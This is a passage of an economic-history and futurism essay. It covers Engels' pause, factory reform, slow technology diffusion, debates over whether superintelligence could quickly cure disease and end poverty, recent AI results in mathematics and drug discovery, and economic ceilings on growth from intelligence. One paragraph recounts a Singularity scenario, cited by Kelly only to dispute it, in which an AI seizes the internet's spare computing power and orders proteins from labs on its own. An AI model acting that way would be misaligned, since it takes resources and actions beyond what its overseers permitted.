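This supports Newitz's argument about wants. Keynes correctly foresaw that people would become rich enough to solve what he called the economic problem, but by then they wanted other things. He also expected abundance to create the "permanent problem" of how to live well with so much free time.

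### Manchester in the 1840s

Engels, whose father part-owned a cotton firm in Manchester, arrived there in 1842 and published *The Condition of the Working Class in England* three years later. He described back-to-back houses around unpaved courts, privies each shared by dozens of people, and a river black with refuse from tanneries and dye works. These problems were already known. James Kay, a physician who worked among the city's poor, had published a study of the cotton workers' districts in 1832, and Londoners had been complaining about coal smoke since the seventeenth century.

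Edwin Chadwick, the secretary of the commission that ran poor relief, published figures on the damage in 1842. In Manchester, the average age at death was 38 among the gentry and professional families, 20 among tradesmen and 17 among labourers and mechanics. In rural Rutland, labourers died at 38 on average, although they earned less than factory hands. The average for Manchester's labourers was so low largely because more than half of their children died before they were five. The figure also makes the city look somewhat worse than it was, because a fast-growing town full of young families has more small children and therefore more early deaths, but that could hardly account for a gap of twenty years.

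### Engels' pause

Meanwhile the country as a whole was getting richer. Between 1780 and 1840, on Allen's figures, British output per worker rose by 46 per cent and the average real wage, which is the wage after allowing for prices, by only 12 per cent. Allen called this Engels' pause. Over the next sixty years output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. The pause was sharpest at the start of the nineteenth century:

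| Growth per year in Britain | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Allen's explanation starts from what the new methods required. In an invented example, every worker needs one loom until an improvement lets each worker mind two. The existing looms now need only half the workers. Until someone saves enough to build more looms, looms are scarce and workers are not, so the loom owners gain and wages stay where they were.

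The outcome would be different if employers could easily use more workers and fewer machines. Economists measure how easily one can replace the other with the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which is zero when production needs the two in fixed proportions. Allen estimated it at about 0.2 for Britain in 1810. Weavers used much the same equipment whatever the local wage, and every new factory job also required housing and streets for the worker who moved to town.

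The money for the looms, houses and streets had to come from savings, and workers on average saved nothing. Allen estimated that capitalists saved about 20 per cent of their profits and landowners about 14 per cent of their rents. If profits and rents each make up a fifth of national income, total savings are about 7 per cent of it. If profits rise to 42 per cent and rents fall to 8 per cent, savings rise to over 9 per cent. In Allen's model, this shift of income towards profits raised investment, and by the middle of the century there was enough capital to match the new technology. From then on wages rose with productivity.

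The slums had a related cause. Savings were limited, so Britain built its industrial cities cheaply and skimped on drains and paving, which the children whose deaths Chadwick recorded had needed.

Allen also ran the model with parts of history removed. Without faster technical progress there was no growth and no rise in inequality, and without population growth wages kept up with output almost throughout. But wages rose after 1860 even though the population grew just as fast, so the second result does not vindicate Malthus, who blamed population for low wages. Allen had fitted the model to the division of income in 1770 and 1860, so it was bound to match those two years, but it also reproduced the timing of the pause in between, which he had not fitted.

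### The dispute over the pause

Nicholas Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, thinks this story is mostly wrong. Using newer data, he estimates that output per worker rose by about 38 per cent between 1780 and 1840, not 46. Allen's own price index raises the wage gain from 12 to 18 per cent. Humphries and Weisdorf put the wage gain at 35 per cent and Clark at 46.5, which would mean there was hardly a pause at all. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer those two estimates, and Allen reports that even Clark's series contains a milder pause.

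Crafts's more important objection concerns prices. Mill workers produced cloth but spent much of their wages on bread, so if cloth got cheaper and bread didn't, they could keep the same share of the mill's income and still be unable to buy more food. To work out labour's share of national income, Crafts therefore divided wages by the price of what Britain produced. He found that the share hardly changed, at about 56 per cent in 1800 and 60 per cent in 1860. Profits grew from 17 per cent of income in 1770 to 31 per cent in 1860, but at the expense of landowners. Allen, however, estimates that labour's share fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to around half.

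If Crafts is right, part of the missing gain went abroad. In 1840 a given quantity of British exports bought only a little over half the imports it had bought in 1801, so foreign customers got British cotton cheaply. The rest had not yet been produced, because by 1820, fifty years into the industrial revolution, output per worker had risen by only 16 per cent and workers' purchasing power by 12. Crafts adds that in earlier economies such rapid population growth would have cut wages by around a quarter, so flat wages were a good result by past standards.

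Allen and Crafts disagree about whether employers took the workers' share. According to the wage series they both use, a labourer born in 1770 could have worked a whole lifetime with very little improvement in what a week's pay would buy. Workers also had less leisure. Allen mentions research by Voth showing that the working year grew longer during these decades, so some of the apparent gain in productivity came from people working more.

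### Who gained, who lost, and when

The long-run gains were large. Life expectancy at birth in England and Wales was about 41 years in 1841 and is now about 81. Around three-quarters or more of the world's people lived in extreme poverty in 1820, compared with roughly one in ten today. British full-time workers worked nearly 60 hours a week in 1870 and now work fewer than 40. Machines were only part of the cause. Clean water, vaccines and antibiotics account for much of the increase in life expectancy, but industrial economies paid for the water systems and laboratories.

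Factory owners gained within a few decades, but the average British wage earner did not gain until around the 1840s, two generations after the first water-powered spinning mills. Some people never gained. Britain had about a quarter of a million cotton handloom weavers around 1820, when the power loom began to spread. Their earnings had already fallen steeply and kept falling. A forty-year-old weaver with a family could not wait for the economy to accumulate enough capital to raise wages, and was competing against children who could mind a power loom for less.

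The worst losses do not appear in the British wage figures. Lancashire's cheap cloth ruined many hand spinners and weavers in India. In 1793 the American inventor Eli Whitney built a labour-saving machine for cleaning cotton, which made the crop profitable across the American South and greatly increased demand for enslaved labour. The United States had about 700,000 enslaved people in 1790 and nearly four million in 1860. Cotton was not the only reason for the increase, but demand from English mills gave slaveholders a far stronger motive to keep and extend slavery.

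### Factory laws, unions and votes

Factories also changed politics. They brought thousands of workers together in one place, where they could organise, and they created large towns with almost no say in government. In 1819, when Manchester had no member of Parliament of its own, cavalry charged a crowd demanding reform there and killed at least eleven people. Parliament gave the city two seats in 1832 but left nearly all of its workers without a vote. Urban working men gained the vote on a large scale in 1867, many rural ones in 1884, and women on equal terms with men only in 1928.

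Factory reform began earlier. The Factory Act of 1833 banned most textile mills from employing children under nine, limited the hours of older children and appointed inspectors to enforce the rules. In 1847 Parliament capped the working day of women and teenagers in those mills at ten hours. Men's hours fell too, because the mills could not easily run without the women and teenagers. Unions, which Parliament had banned in 1799 and 1800, gained full legal recognition in 1871 and used it to bargain for shorter hours and higher pay.

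These institutions developed too late to have ended Engels' pause. Wages began to catch up in the 1830s and 1840s, when most workers could not vote and unions were weak. Allen's model reproduces the recovery without unions or labour laws. He also treats the Corn Laws, which kept bread expensive until Parliament repealed them in 1846, as incidental.

The laws matter much more for the gains that didn't come as wages. An employer who alone shortened the working day would lose business to competitors who didn't, and no individual worker could pay for a sewer. Large British towns began to spend heavily on water and drainage around the 1870s, and the historian Simon Szreter connects this with the votes that working men had just gained in local elections. Death rates in the towns then fell. Higher wages alone had not been enough, as the comparison between Manchester and Rutland suggested.

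The machines were still necessary. In 1750, a ten-hour day would have left a poor family without enough food, and a sewer system needs pumps and cheap bricks. Industry made a shorter working life affordable, but people had to fight for most of a century to get it. On the endpoint view, a superintelligence would make that struggle unnecessary. But British workers won partly because mills could not run without them, and workers may lose that leverage as AI advances.

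### Smoke and carbon dioxide

Industrial smoke killed people in a way everyone could see. In December 1952 a smog in London killed at least 4,000 people, and later estimates are as high as about 12,000. Parliament passed the Clean Air Act four years later, and the smogs ended. Worldwide, the State of Global Air project estimates that polluted air contributed to 8.1 million deaths in 2021, several times the number attributed to antibiotic resistance. About 3 million of those deaths came from household smoke, mostly where people cook over wood, dung or coal because they have nothing cleaner. Household smoke is an older problem than industry, and electric power is one way to reduce it.

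Global warming fits Newitz's description better than any other side effect of industry. Nobody in the eighteenth century could have known that burning coal would warm the planet. According to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the earth's surface was about 1.1°C warmer in 2011–2020 than in the second half of the nineteenth century. In 2024, warming exceeded 1.5°C for the first time in a calendar year. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 how much a rise in carbon dioxide would heat the earth. He assumed that the rise would take many centuries, and later wrote that people in cold countries would enjoy the warmer climate.

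The problem was inconceivable at first, then a curiosity, and by the late twentieth century well understood. Most of the carbon dioxide that people have released from fossil fuels has been released since then. As with antibiotics, the people who burn the fuel get the benefit, while the harm falls mainly on others, many of them not yet born. London could end its smog with one Act of Parliament because the people who made the smoke also breathed it, but no single parliament can control the whole world's emissions.

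Etzler's machines would have avoided most of this damage because they ran on wind, tides and sunshine. The factories burned coal because it was cheap and worked on calm days. Much of the damage came from that choice of fuel, and a society that had known how much harm coal would do might have chosen differently.

### Why the dynamo took forty years

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, yet Crafts finds that steam made little difference to national productivity until after 1830. Electricity also took decades to raise productivity. By the 1880s engineers could generate it centrally and sell it. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, Paul David (1990) reported that electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took about two more decades to supply half. The big rise in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s.

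David attributed the delay largely to the way factories were built. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to every machine. Because shafts lose power over distance, owners built upwards and packed the machines tightly around the shafts. At first many owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel and changed little else.

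The larger gain came from giving each machine its own motor. A manager could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, in a light single-storey building, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. This required a new factory, and abandoning an old one that still worked was unprofitable. Architects, engineers and foremen also had to learn the new layout. David calculated that the spread of electric motors accounted, statistically, for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

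David wrote this to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity, which economists were then debating. An earlier version, David (1989), warned that the comparison has many limits if taken literally. Measured productivity can even fall at first, as *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* points out, because firms pay for equipment and training before their output rises. Cleverer engineers might have thought of the single-storey layout sooner, but they could not have made owners scrap sound buildings at a loss.

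Such a delay can help workers by giving them time to change trades or retire. A technology that spread in five years instead of forty would bring its benefits sooner but leave workers much less time to adjust.

### AI and jobs in 2026

Economists worried about AI have taken Engels' pause as a warning. Crafts discusses Frey's 2019 account, in which industrialists took the gains of progress for decades, and the theory of Acemoglu and Restrepo, in which a new technology first displaces workers and only later creates tasks that people do better than machines. Crafts rejects the parallel because productivity grew too slowly in the industrial revolution, and labour's share of income held up too well, for the period to be a precedent for what people fear from AI.

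Even on Allen's account, the precedent may be too optimistic a guide to AI. British wages recovered after 1840 because machines needed people to mind them, so adding machines made workers scarcer. That depended on capital and labour being hard to substitute for each other. If AI systems can do a job without a person, adding more of them need not raise the pay of people who do that job, and could lower it towards the cost of running the AI.

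The evidence on AI and employment is mixed so far. In an August 2026 update to their study, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement, but employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Wu found in September 2026 that unemployment among graduates had not spiked.

Both findings can be true. A graduate who fails to get a first job as a programmer and instead becomes a sales assistant or returns to university is missing from employment in the exposed occupation but isn't counted as unemployed. Unemployment figures would not show that loss, just as average wages in the 1820s did not show what happened to handloom weavers. But a gap between groups of young workers does not prove that AI caused it. The occupations most exposed to AI include software development, where employers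 hired heavily during the pandemic and later cut back, and higher interest rates hurt software firms more than most.

If AI is responsible, the pattern suggests that employers are hiring fewer beginners while keeping experienced staff. Most people now in work would keep their jobs, and the harm might take years to appear, because today's beginners would normally become the experienced staff of the 2030s.

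## Curing disease and ending poverty with superhuman intelligence

The endpoint view assumes that cancer and poverty persist mainly because nobody is clever enough to end them. In his late 2008 essay *Thinkism*, Kelly uses the title word for the belief behind this view, that intelligence alone can solve problems without experiments, data or time. He argues that a superintelligence would face delays in curing diseases. American factory owners faced a similar delay with electric motors, waiting decades for the full benefit because they had to change their buildings as well as their engines.

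### Why thought alone yields no cure

Kelly grants that people will probably build a machine smarter than themselves, perhaps well before 2045, but he expects "not much" to happen the next day. He is disputing a scenario he quotes from believers in the Singularity. In that scenario, a new AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, works out how to design proteins a few hours later, and emails orders to a dozen laboratories that make short proteins. Couriers deliver the proteins two days later. Once someone mixes them, they assemble themselves into a tiny machine that can build better machines.

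Kelly objects that this confuses intelligence with work. Nobody knows exactly how cells age, and no machine could find out by reading everything published, because some of the necessary data do not exist yet. Someone has to run the experiments, which take days, months or years in living things. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Computer models do not remove the delay, because someone must test each one against the real cell or atom, at the pace of the real thing.

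He expects a super AI to speed up science and to ask questions that no human would ask, but he denies that the discoveries would come at once. He thinks immortality would take many generations of experiments on living organisms. That delay is a problem for Kurzweil, who will turn 97 in February 2045 and hopes to live long enough to benefit. It matters less to the endpoint view, because a cure would still count if it took thirty years.

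Protein folding has since provided a partial test of the argument. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods, which could take a student years for a single protein. Computation replaced far more experimental work than Kelly's essay suggests it would. But AlphaFold had learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century, and its predictions did not lead to self-assembling machines within days.

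### The reply in "Think Twice"

*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, begins by arguing that a smarter mind could have made some discoveries sooner, because people had what they needed long before they made them. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything required to make a hot-air balloon, yet the first recorded flight was in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but nobody used one to discover cells until the seventeenth century.

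Vaccination is a better example than *Think Twice* makes it. The essay suggests that doctors may have needed to know about cells before they could vaccinate, but Edward Jenner did not. Farmers had long believed that cowpox protected people from smallpox. In 1796 Jenner infected a boy with cowpox and exposed him to smallpox about seven weeks later, and the boy stayed well. Kelly is right that thought alone would not have been enough, but those seven weeks were a tiny part of a delay that had lasted for generations.

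These examples cannot show how common the pattern is, because people notice the discoveries that came late for no good reason and forget the many that had to wait for an instrument or a measurement.

*Think Twice* also argues that a clever mind needs surprisingly little data. In one study, half the participants recognised Napoleon in a 6-by-7-pixel picture holding about 168 bits of information. But they recognised him because they already knew his face. The same picture would have been almost no help to someone trying to learn what a stranger looked like. A little data is much more useful when it only has to pick out one answer from a short list. Einstein was in roughly that position in 1905, since physicists had already published the puzzling measurements of light. Particle physicists today have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them, so the collider is a good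 example for Kelly.

The best part of the reply is that a superintelligence could run experiments faster, with less material and many at once, and could choose the most informative ones. *Think Twice* describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each, and imagines warehouses full of such systems.

Drug companies have used robots to test many molecules in parallel since the 1990s, and the results are discouraging. Scannell and colleagues calculated in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. Robots quickly identify molecules that stick to a protein in a dish, but many drugs fail later because blocking that protein does not help patients. More parallel testing speeds up drug development only if the tests predict what happens in the human body.

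The essay's other evidence is the Second World War, during which it estimates innovation ran three or four times faster than before. Engineers had already developed radar and the jet engine when war broke out, though the war certainly sped up work on both. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, employed more than 100,000 people and spent most of its money on plants for producing uranium and plutonium. It is evidence of what brilliant people can do with almost unlimited physical resources.

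*Think Twice* accuses Kelly of believing that a vast increase in thinking speed would make little difference to science, which is not what he wrote. The essay concedes that physical experiments must verify the models. It imagines a mind running ten million times faster than a human one, but to such a mind a six-week mouse experiment would feel like more than a million years. The real disagreement is about how many experiments a cure requires and how short they can be. *Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. That may be true for some problems, but the essay offers no way of telling which.

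### Amodei's five limits

Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* offers a way to judge whether superhuman intelligence could cure disease and end poverty. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in the answer, but he also worked as a biologist. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for weeks. Its owners can run millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

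He rejects two predictions about it. One is the instant Singularity, in which the AI solves every scientific and practical problem within seconds or days. The other is that better-than-human intelligence would add very little, because data and social obstacles already set the pace. He compares the situation to an air force, which gains nothing from more pilots if it has run out of planes. Economists call the gain from one more pilot a marginal return, and Amodei proposes asking about the marginal returns to intelligence: how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He lists five things that can hold a task back:

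- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals run at a fixed speed, and many experiments have to follow one another because each depends on the last.
- **The need for data.** He uses the same example as Kelly, particle physics.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about ten days.
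- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and governments slow things down, sometimes for good reason. Jenner's experiment on a child would be illegal today.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a computer chip can hold only so many transistors.

Most of these limits ease over time. An AI that cannot speed up an experiment on mice might invent a test that doesn't need them, or help build a bigger collider sooner. Like Good, Amodei expects AI to improve itself, but he thinks the effect on the world will be smaller than people imagine because the other limits will still apply.

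### How much faster medicine could go

Computer scientists have a formula for this kind of limit, Amdahl's law, which they use to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. If a fraction *f* of a project is thinking, and AI does the thinking *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Suppose, for illustration, that a drug project takes ten years and that thinking takes up 40 per cent of that time. AI that thinks 100 times faster would cut those four years to about two weeks. The other six years, spent on experiments and trials, wouldn't change, so the overall speed-up would be 1/(0.6 + 0.4/100), or about 1.66. Even infinitely fast AI would save only another two weeks.

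Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, and nearly all the time after that went to testing and manufacturing.

Amodei nevertheless forecasts that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, a tenfold speed-up. His forecast is compatible with the formula's figure because the formula leaves out much of what he expects AI to do.

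Superhuman intelligence could increase the number of new drugs by choosing better candidates for human trials, even if each drug still took six years. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach patients. If better choices raised the success rate to one in three, the same number of trials would produce more than three times as many drugs.

The formula also leaves out how many projects can run at once. A country of geniuses could run hundreds, with enough laboratories and patients. Amodei relies heavily on this parallel work. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years if enough of the work can be done in parallel, but he is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, because some steps have to wait for others.

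Finally, the formula treats the six years of experiments as fixed. If a blood test could show within months whether a treatment was working, and that cut the experiments to two years, the speed-up in the example would rise from 1.66 to 4.9.

Amodei argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work. The statistics support this, since a trial needs about four times as many patients to detect an effect half as large. A trial of a drug that plainly cured people would need far fewer. Regulators cleared the COVID vaccines in about nine months, and he thinks two would have been enough.

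But trials also look for harm. However well a drug works, a trial needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that strikes one patient in a thousand. Some harms take years to appear. Amodei, who hopes to see the human lifespan doubled to 150 years, similarly admits that even if researchers managed this within the decade, they might not know yet.

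His case for the tenfold figure depends mostly on new research tools. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as gene editing or a new kind of microscope, drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that a much larger number of talented researchers could find such tools ten times as often. The same people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Some discoveries also came long after they were possible. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.

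Much of the 25-year CRISPR delay came from a lack of data rather than a lack of insight. Biologists worked out in 2005 that bacteria store fragments of viral DNA between the CRISPR repeats, which they could see only because databases by then held enough viral genomes to compare.

Some of his forecasts go beyond a compressed century. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year, which he takes as a sign that medicine is on course to eliminate most cancer by 2100. A hundred years at that rate would cut deaths by 87 per cent, but he suggests that a reduction of 95 per cent or more is possible. He expects some rare cancers to persist, and he notes that hospital bacteria keep evolving resistance to treatment, which might stop medicine from eliminating infections entirely.

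Amodei thinks longer healthy lives would ease the problem of paying for pensions and health care, but that other challenges will no doubt replace it, such as giving everyone access to the new treatments.

### Mathematics and medicine since 2025

If the five limits are real, AI should advance fastest in fields where thinking is nearly all the work. Mathematics is the clearest case. A problem contains all the data needed to solve it, and a computer can often check an answer in seconds, so there is no need to wait for slow experiments such as studies of aging in mice.

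The research group Epoch AI tests AI systems on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose Tier 4 is at the level of professional research. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent. In between, Epoch found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and corrected them, so the scores are not strictly comparable. But the errors cannot explain much of the rise. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the best system at launch would have solved only about 9 per cent of the rest. Tier 4 problems have known answers, and solving them is easier than deciding what is worth proving.

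Medicine moved more slowly over the same period. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes zasocitinib as designed with AI. It is a daily pill for psoriasis, an immune disease that causes scaly patches on the skin. The Japanese company Takeda bought the drug from Nimbus Therapeutics for $4 billion. AI deserves only part of the credit, because Nimbus also relied heavily on software that simulates the physics of how molecules bind to proteins.

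Zasocitinib works well. In two Phase 3 trials, the large studies that companies run before asking for approval, 33 per cent and 25 per cent of patients on the drug had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 1 per cent on a placebo and 3 to 4 per cent on apremilast, an older pill (Fierce Biotech, 2026, *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data*). In a later trial, 36.5 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had clear skin, compared with 13.9 per cent on deucravacitinib, an approved drug that acts on the same protein (Campbell, 2026, *EADV 2026*).

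Takeda announced in December 2025 that the first two trials had succeeded. Pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that the US regulator, the FDA, should decide on the psoriasis drug by mid-March 2027, some fifteen months later. AI went from 5 to 97.6 per cent on Tier 4 in about the same time.

Insilico Medicine developed rentosertib, an experimental drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, using AI to choose both the protein to target and the molecule to target it with. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained 98 millilitres of lung capacity on average, while those on the placebo lost 20. The trial was too small and too short to show whether the drug prolongs life.

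Jayatunga and colleagues reported in 2024 that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered molecules had passed Phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety. That is well above the usual rate. About 40 per cent had passed Phase 2, which first tests whether a drug helps patients, much the same as for other drugs. The numbers were small and the molecules came from older AI systems. Still, AI seemed to be better at designing molecules than at finding the causes of disease, which is where medicine has the most to gain.

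### The disputed enzyme

The newest evidence comes from Amodei's own company, Anthropic. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), published on 23 September, announced that the company's AI model Claude had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Anthropic asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new examples of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 copies of Claude, working as agents that plan and carry out tasks, searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 examples and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria, and human scientists then tested the finding in the laboratory.

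Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described essentially the same system. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that this work had taken four years and that Anthropic denies his suggestion. Mestre had put drafts of his dissertation into his private Claude account, but says he cannot show that Anthropic took anything. He raises the possibility that information about his work reached the model through training, but thinks it more plausible that Anthropic's scientists supplied more knowledge and direction than the announcement implied. Scripps News notes that mathematicians had made similar complaints about OpenAI's claim to have solved a famous problem in their field.

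The answer matters for estimating the returns to intelligence. If Claude found the system independently, it spotted in 21 hours something a human team had also found, although the team's four years of work covered much more than spotting it. If Claude had absorbed Mestre's results, the episode is not evidence of discovery. If the scientists steered Claude closely, the episode shows experts using a very fast search tool, which is useful but a smaller step.

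Even by Anthropic's account, most of the work is still to be done. Anthropic says such a search can take an experienced scientist weeks to months, so Claude made it many times faster. But nobody knows what the enzyme does, Anthropic has not published the work in a peer-reviewed journal, and finding out whether the enzyme could edit genes will take slow laboratory work. Gustavo Sudre, a professor at King's College London, told reporters that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London thinks robots are still far from being able to do the fiddly experiments that a good student does by instinct. The agents sped up the search, but by Amdahl's law the remaining laboratory work limits how much faster the whole project can go.

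### Why Amodei is less sure about poverty

A cure or vaccine does not end a disease until people receive it. Polio vaccines have existed since the 1950s, and cases of the wild virus have fallen to fewer than 100 a year, as Amodei points out. But the virus has survived in Afghanistan and Pakistan, where war and distrust keep vaccinators away from some children. A more intelligent vaccine designer would have done little to solve those problems.

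Amodei is less confident that AI can end poverty than that it can invent new technology. Greater intelligence helps a lot with invention, but economies are complex and depend heavily on human constraints. He doubts that AI could solve the socialist calculation problem, the difficulty of planning an economy centrally when knowledge of what people need and can do is scattered among millions of them, and he thinks governments should not hand over economic policy to AI even if it could. Corruption and poverty also reinforce each other, and some people may refuse treatments that work.

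He expects health to improve sooner than incomes. He guesses that about half the health benefits of AI could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, because some inventions make delivery easier. A malaria vaccine that worked after one dose would spare health workers repeated visits. A gene drive, a genetic change that spreads itself through a wild population, could wipe out malaria mosquitoes after a few releases.

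Gene drives would make visits by health workers unnecessary but raise the question of who may release them. Mosquitoes cross borders, so one country's decision to release them affects its neighbours. In August 2025 the government of Burkina Faso ordered the research project Target Malaria to stop its work there, shortly after the project had released genetically modified mosquitoes, although these did not carry a gene drive.

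Amodei describes a "dream scenario" in which poor countries' economies grow by 20 per cent a year, with half of that growth coming from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He cites as a precedent the East Asian economies that grew by about 10 per cent a year in the late twentieth century. He calculates that 20 per cent growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in 5 to 10 years.

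The arithmetic works only at the slow end of that range. He puts income in sub-Saharan Africa at about $2,000 per person. At 20 per cent annual growth, it would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, close to China's present level of around $13,000, and population growth would make this take longer. At the East Asian rate, it would be about $5,200 after ten years. He puts income in the United States at about $75,000 per person.

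East Asian countries grew rich largely by employing cheap labour to make goods for export, and Amodei acknowledges that automation may make it harder for countries that have not yet industrialised to do the same.

### Economic limits on growth from intelligence

Kelly's argument about cells has a counterpart in economics. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a Brookings Institution working paper, divide the economy into two sectors. The intelligence sector covers work that people could do remotely, such as writing software or planning a delivery. The physical sector covers work that requires a body or a machine on site, such as driving the lorry, performing surgery or teaching in a classroom. They illustrate this with cooking, which needs both a recipe and a cook, so even a very clever recipe can't produce a meal by itself.

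They combine the two in a standard economic formula. If *P* is physical output and *I* is the output of the intelligence sector, total output is

*Y* = [*τP*^*ρ* + (1 − *τ*)*I*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*).

Here *τ* is the weight of physical work, and *ρ* depends on how easily intelligence can replace it. The elasticity of substitution, which Allen estimated for machines and workers in the industrial revolution, equals 1/(1 − *ρ*). When it is below one, the sectors are complements, and output cannot exceed *τ*^(1/*ρ*) times *P*, however much intelligence the economy adds to a fixed amount of physical work. When it is above one, the sectors are substitutes and output has no such limit.

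The height of the ceiling depends on the numbers used in the formula. The table applies the formula to an economy where *P* and *I* both start at 1 and *P* stays at 1, with a weight of 0.2 on physical work, Kording and Marinescu's illustrative baseline.

| Intelligence, compared with the start | Output if elasticity is 0.5 | Output if elasticity is 0.6 | Output if elasticity is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
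| 10 times | 3.6 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| 100 times | 4.8 | 8.7 | 32 |
| 1,000 times | 5.0 | 10.5 | 154 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 11.2 | about 2 million |

In their main case, Kording and Marinescu set the elasticity of substitution between intelligence and physical work at 0.6. Output then rises about elevenfold at most, which would be an enormous gain for anyone who is poor now. At 0.9 there is still a limit, but it is so high that it hardly matters. The forecast therefore depends on how strongly intelligence and physical work complement each other, which nobody has measured. Kording and Marinescu borrow the 0.6 from studies of capital and labour in American manufacturing, reasoning that capital resembles physical work and labour resembles intelligence.

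They also offer evidence that returns to intelligence diminish. Medical research has become less productive since at least the 1980s, despite more scientists and far more computing power. Computers and communications never added more than about one percentage point a year to economic growth. A study of children with IQs above 140 found that they did reasonably well in life but were not all outstanding. The study had rejected two future Nobel Prize winners because their scores were too low.

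The IQ study compares humans with slightly cleverer humans, so it has little bearing on a mind far more intelligent than either. Falling research productivity is better evidence, but productivity may be falling because the remaining problems are harder, in which case extra intelligence would be more useful. The paper also cites small time savings among workers who used chatbots in 2024, about 5 per cent on one estimate, but those chatbots were much weaker than the agents that searched the DNA database for 21 hours.

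Amodei would dispute the assumption that the amount of physical work is fixed. A superintelligence could design better robots and the factories to build them, and then *P* would grow too. Kording and Marinescu reply that robots get cheaper far more slowly than AI does. An industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and costs about $20,000 now, while the price of a given AI task has recently halved about every six months. Intelligence can also replace physical work without robots, as AlphaFold did by predicting protein shapes that biologists would otherwise have had to measure. If that happened across the economy, the elasticity would rise, which would raise the ceiling.

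In most of their simulations, wages rise as AI takes over the first intelligence tasks and fall as it takes over the last ones, because displaced workers crowd into physical jobs. A higher elasticity, meaning that intelligence replaces physical work more easily, increases total output but makes wages fall further before automation is complete. After that, wages can rise without limit if AI keeps improving. In the baseline, if AI capacity doubles every six months, wages never fall during the transition, but they eventually level off.

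Poor people live mainly on what they earn from work, so they would most need others to share wealth with them under the same conditions that would let intelligence create the most of it. More equipment would also help, since doubling the stock of physical capital in the simulations makes wages rise faster and reach a higher peak. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity at home. A superintelligence could design them a cheaper grid, but someone would still have to pay for the cables and install them.

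## Life without death or necessary work

In the hoped-for outcome, a superintelligence cures ageing and machines produce so much that nobody has to work. Vinge asked in his 1993 paper what people would request if they could tailor the Singularity to their most extravagant wishes. He wanted humans to become their own successors and live as long as the universe could support, with kind treatment for anyone who preferred to stay unaltered, but even this "brightest and kindest world" troubled him.

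### Minds that live for thousands of years

Vinge thought that a mind of fixed capacity could not live forever, because after a few thousand years it would seem more like "a repeating tape loop" than a person. He gave no calculation, and a strict calculation allows far more time before a mind must repeat itself. A mind that stores *N* bits has at most 2^*N* possible states, so an immortal one must eventually return to a state it has been in before. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that an adult remembers about a billion bits. The number of possible states would then have about 300 million digits, while the age of the universe in seconds has 18.

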